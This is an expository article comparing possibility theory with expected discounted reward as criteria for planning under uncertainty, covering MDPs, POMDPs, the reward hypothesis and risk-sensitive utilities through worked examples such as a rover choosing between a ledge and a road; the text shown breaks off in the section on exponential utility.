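# Possibility theory and expected discounted reward as criteria for planning under uncertainty

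## Planning under uncertainty and the two ways of describing it

Planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing actions without knowing for sure what they will lead to. Decision theorists, operations researchers and computer scientists study it, and its applications include robot navigation, factory control, oil exploration and freight logistics. To plan in such a setting, a machine needs a description of what may happen and a rule for ranking its options. Usually the description consists of probabilities and numerical rewards, and the rule is to pick the plan with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less than earlier ones.

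A smaller line of research, built on possibility theory, replaces both the probabilities and the expected-reward rule. Its planners rate how plausible each outcome is, from impossible to entirely plausible, and how satisfactory it is, from unacceptable to fully satisfactory, on one short scale whose levels only indicate order. They then rank plans by comparing levels instead of averaging. Other researchers stay closer to the standard rule, keeping the probabilities but giving bad outcomes more weight than an average would.

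Both the probabilistic and the possibilistic planners start from the same skeleton, the Markov decision process.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a finite set $S$ of states of the world, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking that action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent always knows the current state, even when it is very unsure which state its action will lead to.

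A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Write $\delta$ for a policy and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The expected discounted reward of $\delta$ from a starting state $s$ is

$$V_\delta(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \delta\right], \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Discounting multiplies each reward by the discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. Sabbadin (2013) gives the two usual reasons for discounting. Without it, the sum of rewards over an endless future may have no finite value, and near rewards ought to matter more than distant ones. Kaelbling and colleagues offer another interpretation that doesn't assume a preference for near rewards. If the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted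 total the agent collects before the run stops.

With a fixed number of steps, a planner can do without discounting, but the best action in a state then depends on how many steps remain. With an endless discounted future, the time remaining is always the same, so the agent has no reason to change its action in a given state from one visit to the next. Ronald Howard proved that at least one policy of this unchanging kind is best for all starting states.

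Its value satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a\in A}\left\{R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\right\}.$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. The equation lets a planner choose an action for each state separately instead of comparing whole policies.

Take a robot in front of a jammed door. Waiting earns it 1 per step. Pushing opens the door with probability 0.8, which earns 20 and ends the task; otherwise the robot stays where it was. The immediate expected reward of pushing is $0.8\times 20 = 16$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the equation for the one state that matters reads

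$$V = \max\{\,1 + 0.9V,\;\; 16 + 0.18V\,\}.$$

The standard solution method, value iteration, starts with $V=0$ and repeatedly substitutes the result into the right-hand side of the equation. The successive values are 16, 18.88 and 19.40, and they converge to 19.51, the equation's only solution. Waiting one step before pushing would be worth $1 + 0.9\times 19.51 = 18.56$, so the robot should push at once.

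This calculation depends on the 0.8 chance of opening the door. If the true chance were 0.05, the robot would do better to wait for ever, which is worth 10. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) observe in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planners seldom know such probabilities exactly and have to estimate them from samples, which introduces statistical error. In the robust MDPs they survey, the planner considers a set of candidate transition functions and plans against the worst of them.

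### When the agent cannot see the state

An office robot may be unable to tell one corridor from another, and its sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding to the MDP a finite set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ brings it to state $s'$. An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looked alike, so a POMDP agent needs some memory.

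The memory takes the form of a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the states. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s\in S}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O(s',a,o)$ weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

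Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move blocked at either end leaves the agent in place. The agent can see only whether it is on the goal. It starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. It moves east, and the prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of about 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does not see the goal, so the probability of square 3 becomes zero, and rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is on square 4, although that square looks exactly like squares 1 and 2. It never becomes certain, because its moves may have failed.

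The belief state holds everything in the past that bears on the future. A planner can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation carries over:

$$V^*(b)=\max_{a\in A}\left\{\sum_{s\in S}b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V^*(b^o_a)\right\},$$

where $b^o_a$ is the belief that follows action $a$ and observation $o$. A pleasant consequence is that gathering information needs no special treatment. Stopping to read a sign may earn nothing in itself, yet it can lead to sharper beliefs with higher values, and the equation gives it credit for that. The price is computational. There are infinitely many probability distributions over even two states, so the planner can no longer go through the states one by one.

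Bayes' rule also needs a starting belief. In the row of four squares this was part of the problem, but in practice somebody has to supply it.

### Possibility and necessity

In *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs*, Drougard, Farges and colleagues (2013) imagine a robot that enters a room for the first time and has to find the exit. The robot's wheels may slip at random, and an engineer can estimate how often by repeating the same move a thousand times and counting the slips. The exit, however, has one definite location that the robot does not know, and there is no series of entries into this room from which to calculate a frequency. Possibility theory is a language for this second kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance.

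Zadeh introduced possibility theory under that name in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978), to represent the imprecise information in ordinary language. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had earlier graded events by how surprising they would be, which is the reverse of possibility because a fully possible event causes no surprise. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, credit Shackle as the pioneer and describe Zadeh's work as an independent rediscovery.

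Zadeh's own example of the difference from probability concerns the number of eggs that a man called Hans eats for breakfast:

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat four eggs but never does, so a high possibility does not imply a high probability, though an impossible event must also be improbable. Possibility in this example means what Hans is able to do. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) distinguishes this sense ("it is possible to") from consistency with what an agent knows ("it is possible that"). Planning under uncertainty mostly needs the second sense, and in what follows a possible state is one that would not surprise the agent.

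Zadeh graded possibility with any number between 0 and 1. The planners who work with ordered levels use a finite scale $L$ instead, for instance

$$L=\{0,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac34,\ 1\}.$$

The fractions are only labels. The level $\tfrac12$ is higher than $\tfrac14$ but not twice as high, and adding two levels has no meaning. Apart from comparison, the only operation the scale allows is the order-reversing map $n$, which swaps 0 with 1 and $\tfrac14$ with $\tfrac34$ and leaves $\tfrac12$ unchanged. With evenly spaced labels, $n(x)=1-x$.

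A possibility distribution $\pi$ gives each state a level on $L$, and at least one state must have level 1. Level 0 means that the agent rules the state out. Level 1 means that the state would be no surprise, and several states may have this level. For example, the robot might consider the north wall the natural place for the exit (level 1), the east wall somewhat less plausible ($\tfrac34$), and a staircase in the middle of the floor quite surprising ($\tfrac14$).

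For an event, that is, a set $A$ of states, the theory has two measures:

$$\Pi(A)=\max_{s\in A}\pi(s), \qquad N(A)=n\big(\Pi(A^c)\big)=\min_{s\notin A}n\big(\pi(s)\big),$$

where $A^c$ is the set of states outside $A$. The possibility $\Pi(A)$ is the level of the most plausible state in the event. The necessity $N(A)$ measures how certain the event is, and it is high when everything that would make the event false is implausible. For the event "the exit is in a wall", the possibility is 1, and since only the staircase would falsify it, the necessity is $n(\tfrac14)=\tfrac34$. For "the exit is in the north wall" the possibility is again 1, but the east wall is a serious rival, so the necessity is only $n(\tfrac34)=\tfrac14$. For "the exit is in the east wall" the possibility is $\tfrac34$ and the necessity 0.

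Probability needs only one number here, because the probability of an event determines that of its opposite. With necessity, an event and its opposite can both have the value 0, which represents an agent with no opinion. They cannot both have positive necessity, and an event with positive necessity must have possibility 1, meaning that the agent must find it entirely plausible before being at all certain of it.

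Taking the maximum also means that possibilities do not accumulate as probabilities do, which matters a good deal for planning. A hundred separate mishaps with a probability of 1% each can add up to a serious danger, but if each has possibility $\tfrac14$, the possibility that at least one occurs is still $\tfrac14$.

Dubois and Prade (2015) also discuss a numerical version of the theory, in which degrees are real numbers and an event's possibility and necessity are upper and lower bounds on its probability. This connection between the two theories is not available on the scale $L$, whose levels are ordered but have no magnitude.

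### Total ignorance and the uniform distribution

If the robot knows nothing about where the exit is, a probabilistic planner will usually give every location the same probability, while a possibilistic planner gives every location level 1. These assignments mean different things, even though both treat all locations alike.

Suppose the planner lists the possible locations as "in a wall" and "in the floor". A uniform distribution then gives "in a wall" probability 1/2. If the planner lists the four walls separately, with the floor as a fifth location, that probability rises to 4/5, even though the robot has learned nothing new. If every location instead has possibility 1, then under both lists "in a wall" and "in the floor" each have possibility 1 and necessity 0. More generally, under total ignorance every event that contains at least one state has possibility 1, and every event that leaves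 out at least one state has necessity 0.

Drougard, Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Planning in Partially Observable Domains with Fuzzy Epistemic States and Probabilistic Dynamics*, also object to the uniform belief. They accept it as a subjective probability, meaning the odds at which the agent would bet. But the transition and observation probabilities in a POMDP are often frequencies, and Bayes' rule then multiplies frequencies by betting odds. In their view, this product does not always make sense.

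A Bayesian will not find this complaint very persuasive. On the subjective view of probability, frequencies are good grounds for betting odds, and Bayes' rule is meant to combine the two. The starting belief also matters less as informative observations come in, provided it gave the true state a nonzero probability. The complaint is strongest when observations are few or poor, because the planner then depends most on its starting belief.

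When possibility theory represents total ignorance by giving every outcome possibility 1, it ignores how many outcomes there are of each kind. Consider a robot that must choose where to search first among five places, four of them walls and one the floor. A uniform probability distribution gives the walls a combined probability of 4/5, which is a reason to start there. If every place has possibility 1, "one of the four walls" and "the floor" have the same possibility and the same necessity. Ignoring the count wastes information if the list of places was meaningful, but is honest if the list was arbitrary.

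### Risk aversion and uncertainty aversion

Chance and ignorance can each make an agent cautious. Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with known probabilities and the same or a higher average payoff. Someone who prefers a certain 50 euros to a fair coin toss for 100 euros or nothing is risk-averse. Uncertainty aversion, which economists also call ambiguity aversion, is caution towards options whose probabilities the agent does not know.

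The classic demonstration that they differ is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. Let $p$ be the probability that such a person gives to red in the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies $p<\tfrac12$, and preferring it when black wins implies $1-p<\tfrac12$. No $p$ satisfies both. The prize is the same in every bet, so a dislike of gambles over money cannot explain the pattern. *Uncertainty Aversion with Second-Order Utilities and Probabilities* points out that the standard theory of subjective expected utility derives attitudes to both known and unknown odds from the curvature of a person's utility for money, so it cannot represent people who treat the two differently.

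Possibilistic planning represents caution with the pessimistic criterion, which rates an option by the degree to which every plausible outcome is satisfactory. The optimistic criterion uses the degree to which at least one plausible outcome is satisfactory. Sabbadin calls these attitudes "cautious" and "adventurous". In everyday speech "cautious" would also cover risk aversion, but the axioms behind the pessimistic criterion are more specific. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013) lists among them "uncertainty aversion", under which an agent likes a distribution $\pi$ at least as much as $\pi'$ if $\pi$ gives every outcome a possibility level no higher than $\pi'$ does.

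This is a strong requirement. A distribution with higher levels rules out less, so the axiom means that knowing less never makes an option better, even when the outcome that has become more plausible is an excellent one. The axiom describes an attitude to ignorance only. Risk aversion in the strict sense requires known odds and an average to compare against, and the scale $L$ provides neither.

### The two-route example

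A small example lets us compare the two approaches. A rover can reach a site by a ledge or a road. The ledge is short, and the rover either arrives on time or falls. The road is safe, but the rover will probably arrive late. In the probabilistic description, the rover has a 95% chance of arriving on time by the ledge and a 5% chance of falling. By the road, it has a 10% chance of arriving on time and a 90% chance of arriving late. The reward is 100 for arriving on time, 70 for arriving late, and −200 for falling. The rover chooses only once, so the discount factor has no effect.

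The possibilistic description assigns the same outcomes levels on $L=\{0,\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac34,1\}$. A preference function $\mu$ ranks them by desirability, with $\mu(\text{on time})=1$, $\mu(\text{late})=\tfrac12$ and $\mu(\text{fall})=0$. On the road, arriving late is entirely plausible and arriving on time would be quite surprising. On the ledge, arriving on time is entirely plausible, and a fall has possibility $\lambda$, which is left unspecified.

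| Outcome | Reward | Preference | Ledge, probability | Ledge, possibility | Road, probability | Road, possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 100 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 10% | 1/4 |
| Late | 70 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1 |
| Fall | −200 | 0 | 5% | λ | 0 | 0 |

A late arrival has a reward of 70, nine tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, but its preference level is $\tfrac12$, the middle of the scale. These values are consistent because distances on $L$ have no meaning. The preference level does determine how a late arrival compares with degrees of plausibility, because $\pi$ and $\mu$ take their values on the same scale. The assumption that plausibility and preference can be compared is called commensurability. Someone has to judge, for example, whether being late is more or less acceptable than a fall is implausible. A probabilistic planner instead has to specify how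 many late arrivals are as bad as one fall.

The level $\lambda$ is left unspecified because no formula turns 5% into a level. An engineer with records of fifty falls in a thousand crossings can calculate the percentage directly. An engineer with only photographs of the ledge might say that a fall would be quite surprising ($\lambda=\tfrac14$) or only mildly surprising ($\lambda=\tfrac34$). Setting $\lambda=0$ rules out a fall, and setting $\lambda=1$ makes a fall as plausible as a safe arrival.

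## The case for expected discounted reward, and how it treats risk

A planner that maximises expected reward sends the rover along the ledge, because its expected reward is $0.95\times 100-0.05\times 200=85$, compared with $0.10\times 100+0.90\times 70=73$ for the road. Many people would hesitate to accept a one-in-twenty chance of losing a rover in order to save time. Defenders of the rule can answer this objection well for a single choice, but less completely for a long sequence of choices.

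### The expected utility theorems

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern imposed four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is. Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they find some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates these conditions for agents that act over time.

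Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The rover example shows why this works. By continuity, there is some probability $q$ at which the operator is indifferent between arriving late for sure and a gamble that leads to an on-time arrival with probability $q$ and a fall otherwise. By independence, we can replace a late arrival with that gamble wherever it occurs. The road then becomes a gamble between arriving on time, with probability $0.10+0.90q$, and falling. The ledge is already such a gamble, with probability 0.95 of arriving on time. The operator only has to compare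 these two probabilities, which are the expected utilities of the two routes when arriving on time has utility 1, arriving late has utility $q$, and falling has utility 0.

The rewards of 100, 70 and −200 put $q$ at 0.9, so the road scores 0.91 and loses. An operator can still choose the road without making an arithmetical mistake if their $q$ is above 0.944, in which case the rewards in the table are wrong for them. Similarly, expected utility theory uses a concave utility function, in which each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, to explain why someone would prefer a certain 50 euros to a coin toss for 100.

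Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He derived both a utility function and a subjective probability for every event from conditions on preferences between acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world. Sabbadin cites both theorems as the justification for the POMDP model. Savage's theorem matters more for that model because it supports a starting belief even where no frequencies exist. The common choices in Ellsberg's paradox violate Savage's conditions, and economists still disagree about whether this discredits the choices or the conditions.

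### What discounting and averaging make easy

Neither theorem mentions time. The argument for summing discounted rewards over many steps is mostly computational, and it is a strong one.

Write $T$ for the Bellman operator, which takes a guess $V$ at the value of every state and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. For any two guesses $V$ and $W$,

$$\max_s |TV(s)-TW(s)| \;\le\; \gamma\,\max_s |V(s)-W(s)|.$$

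To see why, suppose the two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state. Their averages over next states then also differ by at most 10. A discount factor of 0.9 cuts the difference to at most 9, and picking the best action cannot widen it. Such an operator is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed point theorem, exactly one value function satisfies the Bellman equation, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. At the jammed door, the successive errors were 3.51, 0.63 and 0.11, shrinking faster than the theorem guarantees.

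Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, state that under mild continuity conditions some stationary policy (the unchanging kind in Howard's theorem) is optimal even among policies that depend on the entire history. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward can therefore ignore how it reached its present state without losing any expected reward. This reduces the computation needed for planning, but it also leads to the criterion's problems with risk.

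Averages have the further advantage that an agent can learn them from samples. In Q-learning, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Each time it tries the action, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big),$$

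where the learning rate $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot at the jammed door values pushing at 10 and waiting at less, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. A push that opens the door raises the estimate to $0.9\times10+0.1\times20=11$. A failed push lowers it to $0.9\times10+0.1\times9=9.9$. Successes outnumber failures four to one, so the estimate climbs until the gains and losses balance, at 19.51. Nobody has to tell the robot that the door opens with probability 0.8, because the updates arrive in that proportion. The method converges to the true values if the robot keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

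When the state is hidden, an agent maximising average utility needs the full posterior distribution over the state, as Simeone (2026) shows in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. An agent that only wants to secure some level of utility with, say, 90% probability can work with just a set of states that contains the true one with that probability, and choose the action whose worst result in the set is best. But finding the best such set also requires the posterior.

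### Penalties for bad outcomes

An operator who prefers the road can raise the penalty for falling. If a fall costs $F$, the ledge is worth $95-0.05F$, which drops below the road's 73 once $F$ exceeds 440. The rover takes the ledge as long as the chance of a fall is below $27/(100+F)$. This limit is 9% with the original penalty of 200, 1% with a penalty of 2,600, and 0.1% with a penalty of 26,900. Maximizing expected reward can therefore produce quite cautious behaviour, but someone has to choose the penalty, and records of past crossings don't contain it.

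How the operator chooses the penalty matters. Suppose the operator raises it until the planner picks the road and then stops. Any value above 440 passes this test, including 441 and 44,000. But on another ledge with a 0.5% chance of a fall and the same alternative road, the rover would cross with a penalty of 441 and refuse with one of 44,000. Asking the operator questions works better. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) combines several reward terms in a weighted sum and fits the weights to a person's answers about which behaviour they prefer. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the procedure ends with the region consistent with all the answers. For the rover, the questions could be about gambles. If the operator refuses the ledge at a 5% chance of a fall but accepts it at 1%, the penalty is between 440 and 2,600, and a question about 2% splits that range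 at 1,250. The result depends on how well the operator understands what a 2% chance means.

Some operators would object that no number is high enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalizes this attitude as an axiom called "Safety First", under which a lottery with any chance of the catastrophic outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery without one. The axiom contradicts continuity, because no mixture of arriving on time and falling can then be exactly as good as arriving late. No single-number reward can therefore represent these preferences, however large its finite penalty for falling, but a pair of rewards can, with one for safety and one for everything else. The planner compares options on safety and uses the other reward only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies for such pairs keep many of the convenient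 properties of optimal policies for a single reward.

This is probably more extreme than what most people mean by "safety first". If the road had a one-in-a-million chance of a fall and a week-long detour had none, the rover would have to take the detour. Exact ties are also rare when the probabilities are estimates, so the second reward would hardly ever affect a decision.

A more moderate operator might set a limit, such as a 3% chance of a fall, and maximise expected reward within it. In general, a penalty for falls cannot reproduce this rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function can replace several only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. Except in degenerate cases, an objective with a limit is not such a sum.

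Limits can make an objective violate independence, however. Bowling and colleagues construct an example, and the rover can illustrate the same problem. With a 3% limit on the chance of a fall, the rover must take the road, because the ledge carries a 5% chance. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the rover chooses a route or waits for an escort and arrives late for certain. Before the toss, a plan to use the ledge carries only a 2.5% chance of a fall, which is within the limit, and it scores 77.5 against 71.5 for a plan to use the road. If the toss then lets the rover choose a route, the chance of a fall on the ledge is 5% again, and only the road is within the limit. The operator must either carry out a plan that now breaks the limit or abandon the plan that was best before the toss. Preferences that satisfy independence never lead to this reversal, which is perhaps the best reason for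 accepting the condition.

### The reward hypothesis

In a long task, utility is assigned to the whole course of events, but the planner needs a reward for each step. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), proposed that rewards for each step are always enough. Under his "reward hypothesis", we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

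Bowling and colleagues state exactly which conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They consider preferences between lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility that the step brings. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation requires a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

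To get one, they add a fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It uses the idea that preferences can differ in strength. A person prefers A to B exactly as strongly as C to D if an even gamble between A and D is as good to them as an even gamble between B and C. The condition is that putting the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, whatever the two futures are. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward function $r$ gives every history a utility that obeys

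$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. A version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean accompanies the paper. The usual criterion is the special case in which $\gamma(t)$ is the same for every step.

Some ordinary instructions violate the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples, one type of which can be illustrated with a rover that passes two stops in a fixed order and should transmit at exactly one of them, no matter which. Let $x_1$ and $x_0$ be what transmitting and staying silent contribute to the total at the first stop, and $y_1$ and $y_0$ the same at the second. The two acceptable plans are worth $x_1+y_0$ and $x_0+y_1$, and the two unacceptable ones are worth $x_1+y_1$ and $x_0+y_0$. Both pairs have the same sum,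 so the acceptable plans cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. If the state also records whether the rover has already transmitted, a reward function can express the instruction. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward function exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

Accepting the hypothesis also means accepting the debatable parts of the four older conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this rules out goals that involve incomparable options, which the agent cannot rank even as equal, or values that cannot be traded off on a common scale.

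Markov rewards nevertheless remain the default. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that the history of rewards has had little to do with what they can express, and that they have been attractive because they suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step solution method based on the Bellman equation. That seems right, and it means that the theorems of the 1940s and 1950s support expected discounted reward less directly than people often suppose, because they justify taking an expectation, but adding up a separate reward for each step requires the extra condition.

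### Caution about the total

The extra condition fails for a natural form of risk aversion. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) describes an agent that can invest in protection before it acts. With protection, its total reward is 20 with probability 99% and −110 with probability 1%. Without it, the total is 40 with probability 90% and −100 with probability 10%. The expected total is 18.7 with protection and 26 without, so a planner that maximises expected reward skips the protection, even though a large loss is then ten times as likely.

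Suppose the operator wants to be cautious about the total reward and uses a concave utility, such as the square root. One option is to take the square root of each reward and add up the results. Dynamic programming still works, but as Mirzanejad and colleagues note, this changes the meaning of the objective. Four rewards of 1 would score 4 and one reward of 4 would score 2, although both plans deliver a total of 4 with certainty. The new objective therefore penalizes uneven rewards even when there is no risk.

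The other option is to take the square root of the total, and then the best action can depend on the past. Suppose the rover reaches a junction with either 0 or 100 points already collected. There it can take a certain 4 points or an even gamble between 10 and nothing, after which the mission ends. With 0 points so far, the certain option has utility $\sqrt4=2$ and the gamble only $\tfrac12\sqrt{10}\approx1.58$. With 100 points so far, the certain option has utility $\sqrt{104}\approx10.20$ and the gamble $\tfrac12\sqrt{100}+\tfrac12\sqrt{110}\approx10.24$. So the rover should take the certain points if it has 0 and gamble if it has 100. No reward for each state and action can make its choice depend on its earlier points in this way, because those points add the same amount to both options.

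Exact planning by dynamic programming requires a criterion that never reverses a preference when the same constant is added to every outcome, and the square root fails this condition. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that, without discounting, the average and exponential utility are the only continuous criteria that allow exact planning. With discounting, only the average does.

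Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion starting from the reward function. They consider two reward functions whose discounted totals rank all possible courses of events in the same order, and prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, one total must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A concave transformation of the total preserves this order but doesn't have this form, so no Markov reward produces it.

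How much this matters depends on what it takes for a reward to "express" a task. If the desired policy only has to be optimal, Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward function exists for every deterministic stationary policy. They use a stricter definition, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because a learning algorithm in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. That requirement is reasonable for learning agents but matters less for a small planning problem with an exact solution. The junction is a problem under either definition because the desired policy is not stationary.

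Their theorem also covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that cannot occur in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, any transformation of the total is possible because the state determines the reward so far.

The general remedy is to add the reward so far to the state. "Junction with 0 points" and "junction with 100 points" become two states, and the reward for each step is the increase in the square root of the total. These increases add up to the square root of the final total, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies again. With discounting, the planner must also track how far the discounting has progressed. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz store the discounted reward so far and the current power of the discount factor as two extra numbers, and prove that an optimal policy needs only these and the original state. Ávila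 Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine the two into a single number, the stock, which changes from $c$ to $(c+r)/\gamma$ after a reward $r$. They built a learning agent that uses the stock to play the video game Pong, and could make the same trained agent aim for different final scores by changing the initial stock.

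A defender of expected reward can therefore accommodate a concave utility of the total by including the running total in the state, but this makes the problem larger. If a task has 1,000 states and gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each of 100 steps, there are up to 101 possible totals, and the enlarged problem can have 101,000 states. With irregular rewards, the number of possible totals may double at every step, so the planner has to round them. Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice. An agent that learns from samples also learns more slowly if it treats each copy of a state separately. As with the fall penalty, someone still has to specify the utility function, and different concave functions, such as the square root and the logarithm, can lead to different routes.

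### Losses in the distant future

Discounting raises a separate problem, even when every outcome is certain, because it gives little weight to distant losses. At a discount factor of 0.95, a certain loss of 200 fifty steps from now counts for $0.95^{50}\times200\approx15.4$, so the planner would accept it in return for 16 points today. If the loss has only a 5% chance of happening, it counts for less than 1. Increasing the penalty is a poor remedy. For the loss to count for 200 at fifty steps, the penalty would have to be about 2,600, and the same penalty would count for almost 2,500 at the next step.

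Whether this is a fault depends on what the discount factor stands for. If the rover has a 5% chance of breaking down for unrelated reasons at every step, it has less than an 8% chance of lasting fifty steps, and 15.4 is the correct expected loss. If engineers chose 0.95 because it made the algorithm run quickly, and the rover will probably work for hundreds of steps, the planner gives too little weight to the danger.

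The natural reply is to move the discount factor closer to 1. The same distant loss then counts for 121 at 0.99 and 190 at 0.999. But raising the factor weakens the contraction, which slows the guaranteed convergence of value iteration. To guarantee a thousandfold reduction in the initial error, a planner needs 135 rounds at 0.95, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. Modern computers can often run that many rounds, so the reply works well for known models of moderate size. It does not address risk in the two-route example, where the rover chooses only once.

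Taking the reply to its limit also changes the objective. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain that, under suitable conditions, the optimal discounted value multiplied by $1-\gamma$ approaches the best long-run average reward per step as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A single loss does not affect an average over an endless run. A fall with a one-time penalty of 200, after which the rover carries on as before, would not lower the average, but a fall that ends the mission and all later rewards would lower it a great deal.

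## Keeping probabilities but changing the criterion

An operator who sends the rover by the road may accept the example's rewards and its 5% chance of a fall, but still object to reducing them to an average. To address this objection, researchers in finance, operations research and robotics keep the whole probability distribution of possible rewards and summarise it with a criterion that gives more weight to the lowest rewards.

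### Exponential utility

Ronald Howard and James Matheson proposed the first such criterion for MDPs in 1972. The planner applies an exponential function to the total reward $X$, takes the average, and converts the result back into units of reward:

$$U_\theta(X)=-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E\left[e^{-\theta X}\right],\qquad \theta>0.$$

Because $e^{-\theta X}$ grows quickly as $X$ falls, bad results dominate the average. The value $U_\theta(X)$ is the certain reward that the agent finds as good as the gamble. As Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain, for small $\theta$ it is close to the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance. The criterion therefore penalizes spread, and a larger $\theta$ makes the agent more cautious.

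At $\theta=0.001$ the ledge is worth 82.7 to the rover and the road 73.0. At $\theta=0.01$ the ledge is worth 33.0 and the road 72.6. The road becomes the better choice above about $\theta=0.0039$. An agent with that $\theta$ finds an even chance of 0 or 100 as good as 45 for certain, so an operator who would swap that gamble for a certain 44 should choose the road, which takes only mild caution. The variance formula is a poor substitute at larger values of $\theta$. At $\theta=0.01$ it gives the ledge 63.6, almost twice the correct figure, because it ignores the skew in the ledge's rewards.

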